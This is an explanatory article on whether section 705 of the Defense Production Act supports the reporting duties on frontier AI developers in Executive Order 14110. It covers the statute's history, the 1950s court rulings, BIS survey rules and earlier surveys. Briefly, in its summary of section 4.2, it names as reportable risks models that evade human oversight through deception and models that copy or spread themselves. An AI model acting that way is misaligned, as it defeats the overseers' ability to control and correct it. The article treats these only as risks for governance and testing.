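# The Defense Production Act's information-gathering power as the legal basis for AI developer reporting

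## What did the 2023 order require AI developers to report, and why did it need a statute?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a United States statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Most of those powers concern production and purchasing, but section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies. The Commerce Department has long used it to survey the industries that supply the military. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to collect information from the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports on how they train their models, how they protect them, and the results of their safety tests.

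President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the Defense Production Act remained in force. Whether this Korean War law about factories was a sound basis for questioning AI companies still matters in practice, because federal officials began telling those companies to report again in October 2026.

### Why an executive order was not enough

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials on how to use powers they already have. On its own, it puts no duty on a private company. To impose one, the president needs a power from the Constitution or, far more often, from an act of Congress. In the best-known case, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War. He could point to no statute that allowed it, and he lost in the Supreme Court.

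This limit did not affect most of Executive Order 14110, which told agencies to write guidelines, assess risks and hire staff. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to the government. The exception was Section 4.2, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to "require" reports from companies, so he had to name a statute.

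In July 2023, three months before the order, the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to test their models for security risks before release, share information about those risks and protect unreleased models from theft. The commitments gave the government no way to obtain test results from a developer that changed its mind or had never signed. President Trump's AI order of June 2026 returned to the voluntary approach. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) pointed out that the order does not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

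### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service history, traces the DPA to the two War Powers Acts of the Second World War. The second of those acts already let the president obtain information, records and reports as needed to enforce that act.

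The original statute had seven titles and let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the titles lapse in 1953. Because the 1950 bill dealt with prices and credit, it went to the banking committees, and their successors, House Financial Services and Senate Banking, still have jurisdiction over the DPA.

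Three titles remain.

Under Title I, the president can make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The Defense Department uses Title I routinely, putting a priority rating in virtually every eligible contract. Civilian agencies use it in emergencies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I at least 73 times between March 2020 and September 2021.

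Title III allows loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase that are meant to get companies to expand the supply of something the national defense needs.

Title VII holds the DPA's general provisions. These include the statute's definitions, rules for voluntary agreements among companies, a reserve of business executives whom the government can call up, and the basis for reviewing foreign takeovers. Title VII also contains section 705, the information-gathering power that Biden used in section 4.2 of his order to require reports from AI developers. Section 4.2 gave developers no orders to fill and offered them no money.

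Every major power in the statute depends on the phrase "national defense", and Congress has stretched that phrase a long way. In 1950 it meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned with the national defense". As Neenan and Nicastro set out, it now covers:

- military and energy production or construction;
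- military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations;
- homeland security, stockpiling and space;
- emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure;
- any activity directly related to the programs on the list.

Congress last widened the definition in 2009, when it added homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would expand it again to emphasize public health events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

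Presidents of both parties have used this latitude. Biden applied Title III to clean energy technologies. Trump determined in April 2026 that natural gas capacity was essential to the national defense, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes one result, $42 million in October 2026 toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Compared with these uses, the claim that advanced AI bears on national defense looks fairly modest. But whether section 705 lets a president put a particular question to an AI company depends on that section's own wording.

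Under section 717, most of the DPA also expires on a set date unless Congress extends it. By 2023 Congress had reauthorized the act 53 times, often for short periods and sometimes late. The powers lapsed for about ten months from October 1990, and Congress backdated the renewal to cover the gap. When Biden signed his AI order, the expiry date was 30 September 2025. Congress later moved it to 30 September 2026, and the stopgap funding bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves it to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives the votes as 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House.

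### What section 4.2 required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two sets of reporting duties. Their stated purpose was to make sure, and to check, that the country would always have "safe, reliable, and effective AI", both for defense needs and for protecting critical infrastructure. The DPA uses the terms "national defense" and "critical infrastructure" too. Biden cited the act as a whole here, without specifying section 705.

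The first set of duties fell on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. To count as dual-use under the order, a model had to meet a string of conditions. Its training data had to be broad, and its training generally had to use self-supervision, in which the model learns from raw data (by predicting the next word of a text, for instance) without people labeling the examples. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Last, it had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health or safety. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

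- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

Safeguards made no difference to the classification. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents still counted if the knowledge was there underneath.

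A company within this definition had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis" about three matters. One was training, which covered any current or planned work on such a model and the physical and cybersecurity protections around it. Another was the model weights, the numerical parameters that help determine what a model outputs for a given input. The company had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how it protected them. Weights matter to security officials because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can try to strip out its safeguards.

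The third matter was red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously or fail. Companies had to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. NIST had 270 days to write that guidance. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying or spreading itself.

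The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, described section 4.2 as imposing "testing and reporting requirements". "Reporting" is the more accurate half of that description, because the interim wording required a company to give the government the results of tests it "has conducted", and a developer that had run none had no results to send. Section 4.2 also did not require anyone to seek approval before training or releasing a model, or to hold back a model that performed badly. Because the duties were about disclosure, an information-gathering statute was at least a plausible source of authority for them.

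The second set of duties applied to more than AI developers. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report doing so, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. This could include a firm that only rented out machines and never trained a model.

Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden needed a different law for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which a president can use only after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. He invoked no emergency for the domestic reports, but for the reports on foreign customers he relied on a cyber emergency dating from 2015, a step he explained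 to Congress in a message that appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

### The interim thresholds

The order defined a dual-use foundation model largely by what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. A company planning a model therefore needs another way to tell whether it must report. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to set the lasting technical conditions in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the order set thresholds based on computation, which a developer can estimate in advance from its chips and schedule.

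The reporting duty applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The order covered a computing cluster if its machines were in a single data center and connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

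The two measures fit together. A cluster exactly at the speed threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the general model threshold in

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds,

and a million seconds, at 86,400 seconds to the day, is about 11.6 days. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it the same job would take about 29 days. The biological threshold is another matter: the same cluster at full speed would pass it in 1,000 seconds, or roughly 17 minutes. A developer could cross that line with far less hardware than the cluster rule had in view.

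Computation is a crude measure of danger, because a model above the threshold may be harmless and a more efficient training method can produce a dangerous one below it. The interim wording also left unclear whether planned models counted. It applied to any model that "was trained" above the threshold, while the duty itself covered training still being planned. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that was to collect the reports, included companies that were only planning such models.

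### Timeline

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the reporting duties in section 4.2.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS sends a mandatory survey to companies it has identified as developing or planning the largest models. Three days later the news reaches the press, in Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.
- **11 September 2024:** BIS proposes a rule that would turn the one-time survey into quarterly reporting.
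- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **9 October 2026:** A White House task force tells AI companies that they must report and fix security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that its statement specified no penalties.
- **11 December 2026:** Most of the DPA expires unless Congress extends it again.

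## What can the government demand under section 705?

Section 705 has five short subsections, and most of the power is in one long sentence at the start. The current text is the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, which lawyers cite as 50 U.S.C. 4555. The opening sentence entitles the president to:

- obtain information;
- require people to make reports and keep records;
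- inspect books, records and other writings, and also premises and property;
- take sworn testimony.

The president can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can put an ongoing duty on everyone who fits a description, while a subpoena is a legal demand addressed to a particular person. "Otherwise" allows other methods, such as the questionnaires that BIS normally sends.

These powers go well beyond what a survey program needs. The wording alone would allow an official to walk through a data center or question an engineer under oath about a training run. The president does not have to declare an emergency first, and the section does not limit how often the government may ask for information.

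The government can demand information from "any person", which the DPA says includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, any other organized group, and state and local governments. BIS read "includes" as leaving the list open, and added the federal government in the Federal Register's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015). BIS also pointed out that an organized group need not be a business, so universities, charities and labor unions can all receive a survey. A nonprofit AI laboratory therefore has no special protection. A firm that only supplies the industry under study can be surveyed too, because BIS considers a remote connection enough, such as that of a raw materials supplier several transactions away from the finished product.

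The tighter limit is on the purpose of a request. Whatever the president asks for must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", for enforcing or administering the DPA and the rules and orders under it. "Appropriate" is a looser test than "necessary", and "in his discretion" makes it hard for a company to argue that a question was pointless. But the information still has to serve the DPA, so a president could not use section 705 to collect evidence for a tax audit.

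The purpose test is easy to meet when the government is already using another DPA power. If the Defense Department has put a priority rating on an order for engines and the engines are late, officials can look at the factory's books to see whose orders it filled first. A general study of an industry, unconnected to any order or loan, is harder to describe as administering the act.

### The 2003 amendment

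Commerce had been running such studies since the mid-1980s and had required companies to answer its questions. In 1988, Executive Order 12656 directed the Secretary of Commerce to assess whether industry could support the national defense. But an executive order cannot expand the powers a statute grants, and section 705 did not mention industry studies.

Karan Bhatia, then Commerce's deputy under secretary for industry and security, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2003 that he was confident Congress had always intended the power to cover these studies. He said it "would be helpful" to have that intent in the text (Bhatia, 2003, *Statement of Karan K. Bhatia*).

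The House Committee on Financial Services' April report, *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003), had already presented the new sentence as one of three minor changes that the act's most regular users had requested. In the only dissent printed with the report, Representative Ron Paul attacked the DPA as a whole and did not mention surveys.

In December 2003, under the heading "Clarification of Presidential Authority", Congress specified that the president's authority under section 705 "includes the authority to obtain information in order to perform industry studies". Those studies must assess the capabilities of the US industrial base to support the national defense.

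Both sides can use this history. A government lawyer would stress the word "includes", which makes industry studies one example of a wider power. A company's lawyer would answer that Commerce wanted the sentence because the wider power was uncertain, so a questionnaire that is not really a study of industrial capability has to rely on the older, vaguer test. Either way, the statute has clearly supported ordinary industrial base surveys since 2003, and the dispute over AI is about whether safety reports belong in such a survey.

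Congress's earlier amendments were smaller. In 1951 it confirmed that the president could administer oaths, and in 1952 it gave people under subpoena the right to a lawyer and to a record of their testimony. In 1970 it removed a grant of immunity for individuals who had to testify after claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. In 1992 it raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000.

### The limits, and how BIS reads them

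Section 705 requires the president to issue regulations that restrict the power in two ways. Officials may use it only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if they are sure that no adequate and authoritative data are available from a federal or other responsible agency. Because Congress left the details to regulations, the agency that writes them has considerable discretion.

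The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used some of that latitude in its regulations, which bar it from asking for adequate data "already available to BIS" from a federal or other authoritative source. On this reading, BIS can demand data that another agency holds if that agency cannot or will not share them. BIS gives an example in the supporting statement for its survey program, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*. The Census Bureau collects some basic corporate data, but the law forbids it to release information on specific companies. The reading is sensible enough, since BIS cannot use data it cannot get, but it means that a company cannot refuse to answer simply because it has already given the information to another part of the government.

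BIS mostly enforces the limit on scope and purpose itself. Its staff "of appropriate competence and authority" decide whether a survey meets the limit. A company that disagrees can ask BIS for an exemption, but the regulations provide no appeal to anyone else. Its remaining option is to refuse to comply and argue in court that the survey exceeds the limit.

The statute adds some smaller protections. A company can keep its original records where they are if it gives the government a certified copy, or agrees with the government on what they contain. Subsection (d) restricts the disclosure of confidential answers.

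### What happens to a company that refuses

The government has two routes, and it does not have to finish one before trying the other.

Anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 or its regulations require commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government has to prove that the failure was willful, so an honest mistake on a form is not a crime.

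The second route goes through a civil court. BIS can issue a subpoena for the missing answers. If the company ignores the subpoena too, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. The next section of the DPA also lets the government seek an injunction against a violation of the act. The Attorney General controls all such litigation, so BIS cannot take a company to court on its own.

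A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. Contempt is a more serious threat, because section 705 does not limit the penalty a court may impose for it. An executive who decided to ignore the survey could also be sent to prison.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not expect every recipient to answer its surveys. When it estimated the surveys' labor cost in 2025, it assumed that 75 percent of recipients would respond, or 21,000 out of 28,000 a year. Some of the other 7,000 may have valid exemptions, but an agency that expects so many unanswered surveys probably does not take every nonrespondent to court. BIS could notice missing replies much more easily if it surveyed only a dozen or so AI developers.

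### From Congress to a questionnaire

Section 705 gives its powers to the president. President Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates most DPA powers to departments. Under section 104(d)(2) of the order, the Secretary of Commerce must "perform industry analyses to assess capabilities of the industrial base". Section 802 of the order delegates the president's Title VII authorities, including section 705, to agency heads for use in their delegated tasks. Commerce then delegated its share to BIS.

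Section 802(b) of the order lists what agencies' delegated authorities "shall include", and it mentions the subpoena power in connection with Title I orders, Title III financing, a report on defense trade and the review of foreign investment, but not industry analyses. A company fighting a survey subpoena could therefore argue that the president never gave Commerce the power to issue one for an industry analysis. The government could reply that the word "include" does not make the list exhaustive, and that section 802(a) had already delegated the Title VII powers in general terms. The government probably has the stronger argument, and the criminal penalty does not depend on a subpoena in any case.

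BIS has also been slow to update its citations. Obama's 2012 order revoked the paragraph of Executive Order 12656 on industry studies and replaced it with an equivalent, but the proposed reporting rule for AI, in the Federal Register (2024), still cited both orders as authority for the survey program. The outdated citation doesn't affect BIS's authority, because the 2012 order is enough by itself. President Trump's March 2026 amendment to that order, the Executive Office of the President's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), changed only a delegation concerning energy supplies and left the one for industry studies unchanged.

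In 2015, BIS issued regulations for its mandatory surveys, 15 CFR Part 702. By then Commerce had been sending such surveys for about thirty years, and BIS had been deciding on exemptions and extensions under internal policies. BIS received only two comments on the draft regulations, one of which was largely about insurance law and the constitutional rights of corporations, and made no changes in response to either.

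Companies can read the full text of Part 702 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys*. A survey arrives with a letter that sets a deadline, and every recipient must send back a "complete and adequate response" by then. A company that gives totals where BIS asked for specifics has not complied. Nor can a company refuse because it has promised a customer confidentiality, since BIS holds that the statutory duty overrides private agreements. (The DPA separately protects people from liability for damages that result from complying with its rules.)

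BIS may excuse a recipient that:

- has no physical presence in the United States;
- has no direct or indirect association with the subject of the survey;
- closed more than 12 months before the survey arrived;
- has been in business for less than a year;
- could not practically respond, or would have to spend an undue amount of time doing so.

Two of these exemptions could matter in AI. A foreign developer with no American office can ask for one, and would be hard to bring before an American court anyway. A new laboratory can also ask, though an AI company less than a year old may already have the money and chips to train a very large model. BIS can refuse either request. A company that asks for an exemption should keep preparing its answers, because the request does not pause the deadline. Extensions are usually for two weeks at most.

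Under these rules, a company has no duty to report until BIS issues a survey, as Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* pointed out in its discussion of the 2024 proposal. In 2015, BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises". The statute does not limit BIS to that practice, since it lets the president require reports by regulation, but quarterly AI reporting would have departed far from what Part 702 was for.

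### Why the survey needs a control number

The duty to answer a BIS survey also depends on the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, which is meant to stop agencies from burdening the public with unnecessary forms. Under the act, agencies must submit their information requests to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and regulations. OMB gives each approved request a control number. If a request covered by the act does not display a currently valid number, nobody has to answer it and the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring it, so a mandatory BIS survey would become voluntary if its number lapsed.

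BIS used to get separate approval for each survey, which could take a long time. It now relies on an umbrella clearance, number 0694-0119, for its industrial base surveys. The argument for this is that most of the surveys cover the same topics (employment, suppliers, finances, production, research and investment) and differ mainly in the industry, though some contain a few non-standard questions.

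For the AI reports, BIS decided to use the same clearance. A "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" appears in its 2025 supporting statement, in a list of recent surveys that also covers flu vaccines and older types of computer chips. BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under 0694-0119 too. It estimated that they would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total and saw no need to change the overall burden estimate, which was 308,000 hours in the 2025 statement:

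28,000 companies × 11 hours = 308,000 hours.

The 5,000 hours are under 2 percent of the total, but they would fall on very few companies. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the reporting thresholds at the time. With 15 companies, the estimate comes to about 333 hours each, or 30 times the average for an ordinary survey. The questions about red-team tests and the security of model weights also differ from the usual ones about staffing and sales. BIS was putting a new kind of reporting through a process designed for routine surveys. That doesn't make the clearance invalid, since OMB can approve unusual questions, but a company looking for a defense against penalties would have had reason to check that OMB had approved the questions it received.

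### A question and an order to the same company

Section 705 lets the government require companies to provide information, but not license their products, ban them or order changes to them. For example, suppose a company called Larkspur trains large AI models on its own computing cluster and sells access to banks and hospitals. The government could use section 705 to require Larkspur to provide information about its models, but not to stop it from selling access to them.

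Suppose BIS sends Larkspur a survey to find out how much computing power the company has, where its chips come from, who its largest customers are and how it protects its model weights. Larkspur must answer in full by the deadline, without payment, and must name its customers even if it has promised them secrecy. Suppose Larkspur reports that the weights are on a poorly protected server and that, in its own tests, the model gave useful help with making a pathogen. Section 705 does not let BIS order Larkspur to secure the server, retrain the model or delay its release. BIS can ask more questions, inspect the server and, within the confidentiality rules, pass what it has learned to other officials, but Larkspur can go on selling in the meantime.

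Suppose the Defense Department needs computing time for a military program and uses Title I to place a rated order (a contract with a priority rating) for three months on Larkspur's cluster. Larkspur must accept the order and, if it conflicts with other work, serve it before the banks and hospitals. If Larkspur needs extra equipment for the job, it passes the rating on to its suppliers, who must also put that work first. Bhatia described this process in 2003 and noted that the agency and the contractor usually agree on terms quickly. When they cannot, Commerce steps in to settle the dispute.

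The government pays Larkspur for the computing time, but the order disrupts its business in a way that a questionnaire does not. The Obama administration's executive order therefore requires steps for such an order that it does not require for a survey. A cabinet secretary must first determine in writing that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Before the government can control how a material or service is distributed across the civilian market, a secretary must make a further finding and the president must approve it.

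Officials can use section 705 before or after they issue an order. If Larkspur accepted the military order and then ran the banks' jobs first, officials could use section 705 to inspect its records and find out. They can also conduct a survey before issuing any order, to learn whether they need one. In the Federal Register, BIS gave a similar reason for the AI reports, saying that the information would help the government decide whether it had to stimulate the development of models that the defense industry could use.

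## How was the survey power used in peacetime before AI?

Section 705 began as a way to enforce price controls. The original DPA let the president cap prices, and officials could not enforce a cap without seeing what sellers charged. The Office of Price Stabilization, a temporary federal agency, enforced the caps during the Korean War. Two of its investigations, both of car dealers in Seattle, led to appeals court rulings on the scope of the power.

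### The Seattle car dealers

In March 1952, price officials spent about ten days examining the records of the car dealer Westside Ford, and then proposed to microfilm them. The company's lawyer refused and stopped the inspection. The next day the officials issued a subpoena for documents on every new car the company had sold since December 1950. Westside Ford ignored the subpoena, lost in the district court and appealed.

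In *Westside Ford, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Bone (1953) rejected all of the company's objections. One concerned the rule that a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it starts. The local enforcement director had filled out a form defining the purpose as checking compliance with the price regulations for new cars, which meant any possible violation in any sale. Bone agreed that the definition was that broad but upheld it, reasoning that the regulations were so complex that officials could not know in advance how a dealer might have broken them.

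He also held that officials did not have to show the company their definition. In his view, Congress wanted to make a responsible official think each inquiry through before starting it, and the company would learn from the subpoena itself which documents to produce. On this reading, the rule does little to help a company that wants to resist.

Bone was almost as generous to the government on relevance. The officials wanted to see what Westside Ford had spent on preparing cars for delivery, because they suspected dealers of charging for work they never did. The company objected that the regulations controlled its prices, not its costs. Bone found "some plausibility" in this but declined to settle the point, since the records might still reveal a violation. He added that officials did not need probable cause, and that inconvenience to the company was no defense. He also rejected the argument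 that officials could read records but not copy them, because they would then have to memorize hundreds of documents.

The following March, Judge Bone (1954), in *Wockner v. United States*, ruled against a second dealer, who had objected under the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The judge found the demand specific enough to be a reasonable search. The privilege against self-incrimination did not protect the dealer, because the price regulations already required him to keep most, if not all, of the records demanded.

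The judges themselves also questioned whether there was anything left to investigate, since price controls had expired on 30 April 1953. Bone observed in a footnote that section 705 was still in force and that the dealer could probably still face criminal penalties for old overcharges.

Both rulings give the government broad freedom in how it investigates. They give less guidance on what it may investigate, because in each case officials were checking whether a seller had obeyed a price ceiling under the same act. The court in Bone did not have to decide whether section 705 also covers a general study of an industry that has broken no rule, and later judges have had few chances to decide it. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found surprisingly little litigation over the DPA outside reviews of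 foreign investment. Most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

### From inspections to industry studies

Presidents used the DPA much less after the Korean War. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Levin (2025) reported finding no use of the Title III financing powers between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s. Commerce's industry studies date from the end of that period. Its Bureau of Industry and Security lists 65 completed studies, the first on bearings in 1986 and the most recent in the 2020s.

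Many of the studies covered plainly military subjects, such as ejection seats, high-performance explosives, parachutes and the supply chain of the C-17 transport aircraft. Others covered footwear, textiles, welding, biotechnology, and assistive technology for people with disabilities. In 1995 Commerce and the National Security Agency studied the international market for encryption software. The studies have included civilian industries from early on, and almost all of them took place when the country was not fighting a war that required industrial mobilization.

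The list is weaker evidence about section 705, because BIS does not give the legal basis for each study or identify the ones that companies had to answer. One of the 65 studies, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), was based partly on a questionnaire to companies and universities, but Commerce cited two defense authorization acts as its authority, not the DPA.

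Commerce was worried that the AI industry was too weak. It estimated the world market at about $900 million in 1993, and the surveyed companies had together lost about $11 million on $224 million of revenue over four years. Of the 34 companies that gave a view on America's position, half thought the country's lead was eroding and that it had already fallen behind in some areas. Commerce wanted more research money for the industry and did not ask whether AI products were dangerous. Baker noted that BIS had not published another assessment of AI by 2021.

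When President George H.W. Bush signed a reauthorization of the DPA in 1992, he warned that in peacetime one of its provisions, which Baker identifies as section 705, "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. The warning did not end Commerce's studies. The department completed studies of robotics, gears and forging during Bush's term and dozens more after it.

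### How a routine assessment works

Another federal agency, Congress, the president or an industry can ask Commerce for an assessment, and the requester pays for it. Commerce completed or was working on 17 assessments in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, according to *Defense Production Act*, a 2025 review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Each assessment generally takes one to two years.

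Congress requests some of the surveys by law. For example, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required the *U.S. Microelectronics Industrial Base Assessment* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Other requests come from several agencies at once. In June 2012, BIS began a survey of the space industry with the Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. BIS's *U.S. Space Industry ‘Deep Dive’ Final Dataset Findings* attributes the survey to the government's limited knowledge of the smaller companies further down the supply chain. Defense agencies know their own contractors but often don't know who supplies them.

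BIS tests a draft questionnaire with government and university experts and companies in the industry, then sends the final version as a spreadsheet. Besides standard topics such as staffing, finances and production, the questions usually cover a company's locations, customers and competitive outlook, and the effects of export controls.

A survey recipient usually has to supply three years of past figures and a forecast for the next year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks few open-ended questions, because they take the longest to answer and produce the least information, and it lets small companies give some figures as totals. A company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct. On the page for its recent survey of drug ingredient makers, BIS tells companies that their answers will not affect their chances of government funding and that it understands forecasts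 are speculative.

The surveys are a cheap way for the government to learn about an industry. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated its own yearly cost at $576,876, which covers four employees and their overhead. It estimated the cost to companies, in staff time, at $13.3 million, about 23 times as much. Other agencies ask BIS to run surveys partly because many of them have no legal authority to make companies answer.

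Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which coordinates the government's use of the DPA, had a different complaint, telling GAO that past assessments had been too narrow to reveal all the shortfalls across American industry.

### The telecommunications survey of 2011

In April 2011, at the Defense Department's request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to dozens of telecommunications, software and information technology companies, including AT&T and Verizon. In the paperwork for its *National Security Assessment*, BIS explained that defense officials wanted to manage the risks that the globalization of commercial communications technology posed to their information and weapons systems.

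Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) form, the *National Security Assessment*, was routine. In the introduction, BIS told companies that it mainly wanted to know how often they replaced network equipment, how they bought and maintained it, and what affected the reliability and integrity of their networks. The form was 55 pages long, including instructions and definitions, and asked about companies' operations from 2006 to 2010. BIS expected it to take a company 14 hours on average to complete. Employees had to type each answer or choose it from a drop-down menu, because BIS could not process pasted text. The inventory of installed equipment took up 13 pages, counterfeit equipment took up one, and security and network "anomalies" took up another.

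Press attention centered on the survey's security questions. Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described the survey as a hunt for Chinese cyber-spying, in a report that the Washington Examiner also ran as *Obama invokes Cold-War law to unmask Chinese telecom spyware*. Companies had to account for foreign-made hardware and software on their networks and disclose security incidents, such as the discovery of "unauthorized electronic hardware" or of suspicious equipment that could copy or redirect data. Members of Congress were then investigating two Chinese manufacturers, Huawei and ZTE, which denied ties to the Chinese government and military.

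The industry had objected well before the story broke. Fierce Network's *Commerce Department probed carriers over Chinese equipment security concerns* quotes a letter of 8 June 2011 to Commerce Secretary Gary Locke from two trade associations, CTIA and the U.S. Telecom Association. The associations did not know how the government would use or share the data, and they were more worried because Commerce had invoked the DPA. CTIA argued that the administration was breaking with a tradition of carriers giving the government information voluntarily.

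Eighty-nine network operators answered the survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a one-page summary that listed the survey's topics but none of its findings, and restricted the full report to authorized government personnel. The public therefore never learned from the survey whether any operator had found suspicious equipment.

This is the most useful of the older surveys as a precedent for AI reporting. The government used section 705 to make commercial companies disclose security failures in civilian systems, even though the industry objected and there was no emergency. However, the Defense Department had a direct interest because its own systems depended on such commercial technology, and the survey was a single request about equipment that companies had already installed.

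### Surveys for tariff investigations

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports if Commerce finds that they threaten to impair national security. To decide this, Commerce needs much the same evidence as for an industrial base assessment, because both require knowing whether domestic producers could supply the country in a crisis. Nine of the 65 studies on BIS's list are about the effect of imports on national security. Three of them cover crude oil, and the others cover bearings, uranium, plastic molding machines, gears, ceramic packages for computer chips, and iron ore and semi-finished steel.

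BIS investigated uranium again in 2018 and 2019, this time using section 705 to require survey responses from both the companies that mined and processed uranium and the utilities that ran nuclear plants. The mining and processing companies mostly wanted protection from imports, but the utilities did not, since import limits would have raised their fuel costs. Commerce found that uranium imports threatened national security. President Trump disagreed and declined to restrict them in July 2019. Commerce later published its report.

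Here BIS used information obtained under the DPA to support a decision under another statute. Section 705 information has to serve the DPA, but the two purposes overlap heavily. A study of whether American uranium producers can meet defense needs is an industry study even if the president also uses it for something else.

### Two requests about computer chips

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, Commerce asked manufacturers and their customers about inventories, orders, delivery times and bottlenecks. It published the questions as a request for public comments, so nobody had to answer. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made clear that she could compel companies to answer if they did not cooperate, and according to reports at the time, the administration was considering using the DPA. Foreign manufacturers were reluctant to hand over data about their customers.

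More than 150 companies and other organizations responded by the November deadline. The following January, Commerce published aggregate results, which showed that chip users' median inventory had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to under five days in 2021. Because Commerce never issued a compulsory survey, the episode shows only that the threat of one can be enough to get responses, and it sets no precedent for what a company must answer.

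The second request was compulsory. In January 2024, the same month as the AI survey, BIS began asking American companies how they used older-generation chips and where the chips came from. These chips are cheap, but cars, medical devices and weapons depend on them. The government feared that subsidized Chinese factories would drive other suppliers out of business.

BIS published its findings in December 2024. About two-thirds of the products that companies reported on contained chips from Chinese factories, and about half of the companies could not tell whether their products contained any. Later that month the Biden administration opened a trade investigation into Chinese older-generation chips. This survey closely fits the 2003 wording of section 705. BIS asked American industry about a dependence that could matter in a war, published the totals, and left any action to officials using other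 laws.

| Use | Who answered | Main questions | One-off? | Published | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price inspections, 1952 | Seattle car dealers (compulsory) | Sales and service records | Yes, for each investigation | No industry study | Two dealers appealed and lost |
| Telecommunications, 2011 | Network operators (compulsory) | Equipment, purchasing, security incidents | Yes | One-page summary without findings | Letter from two trade associations |
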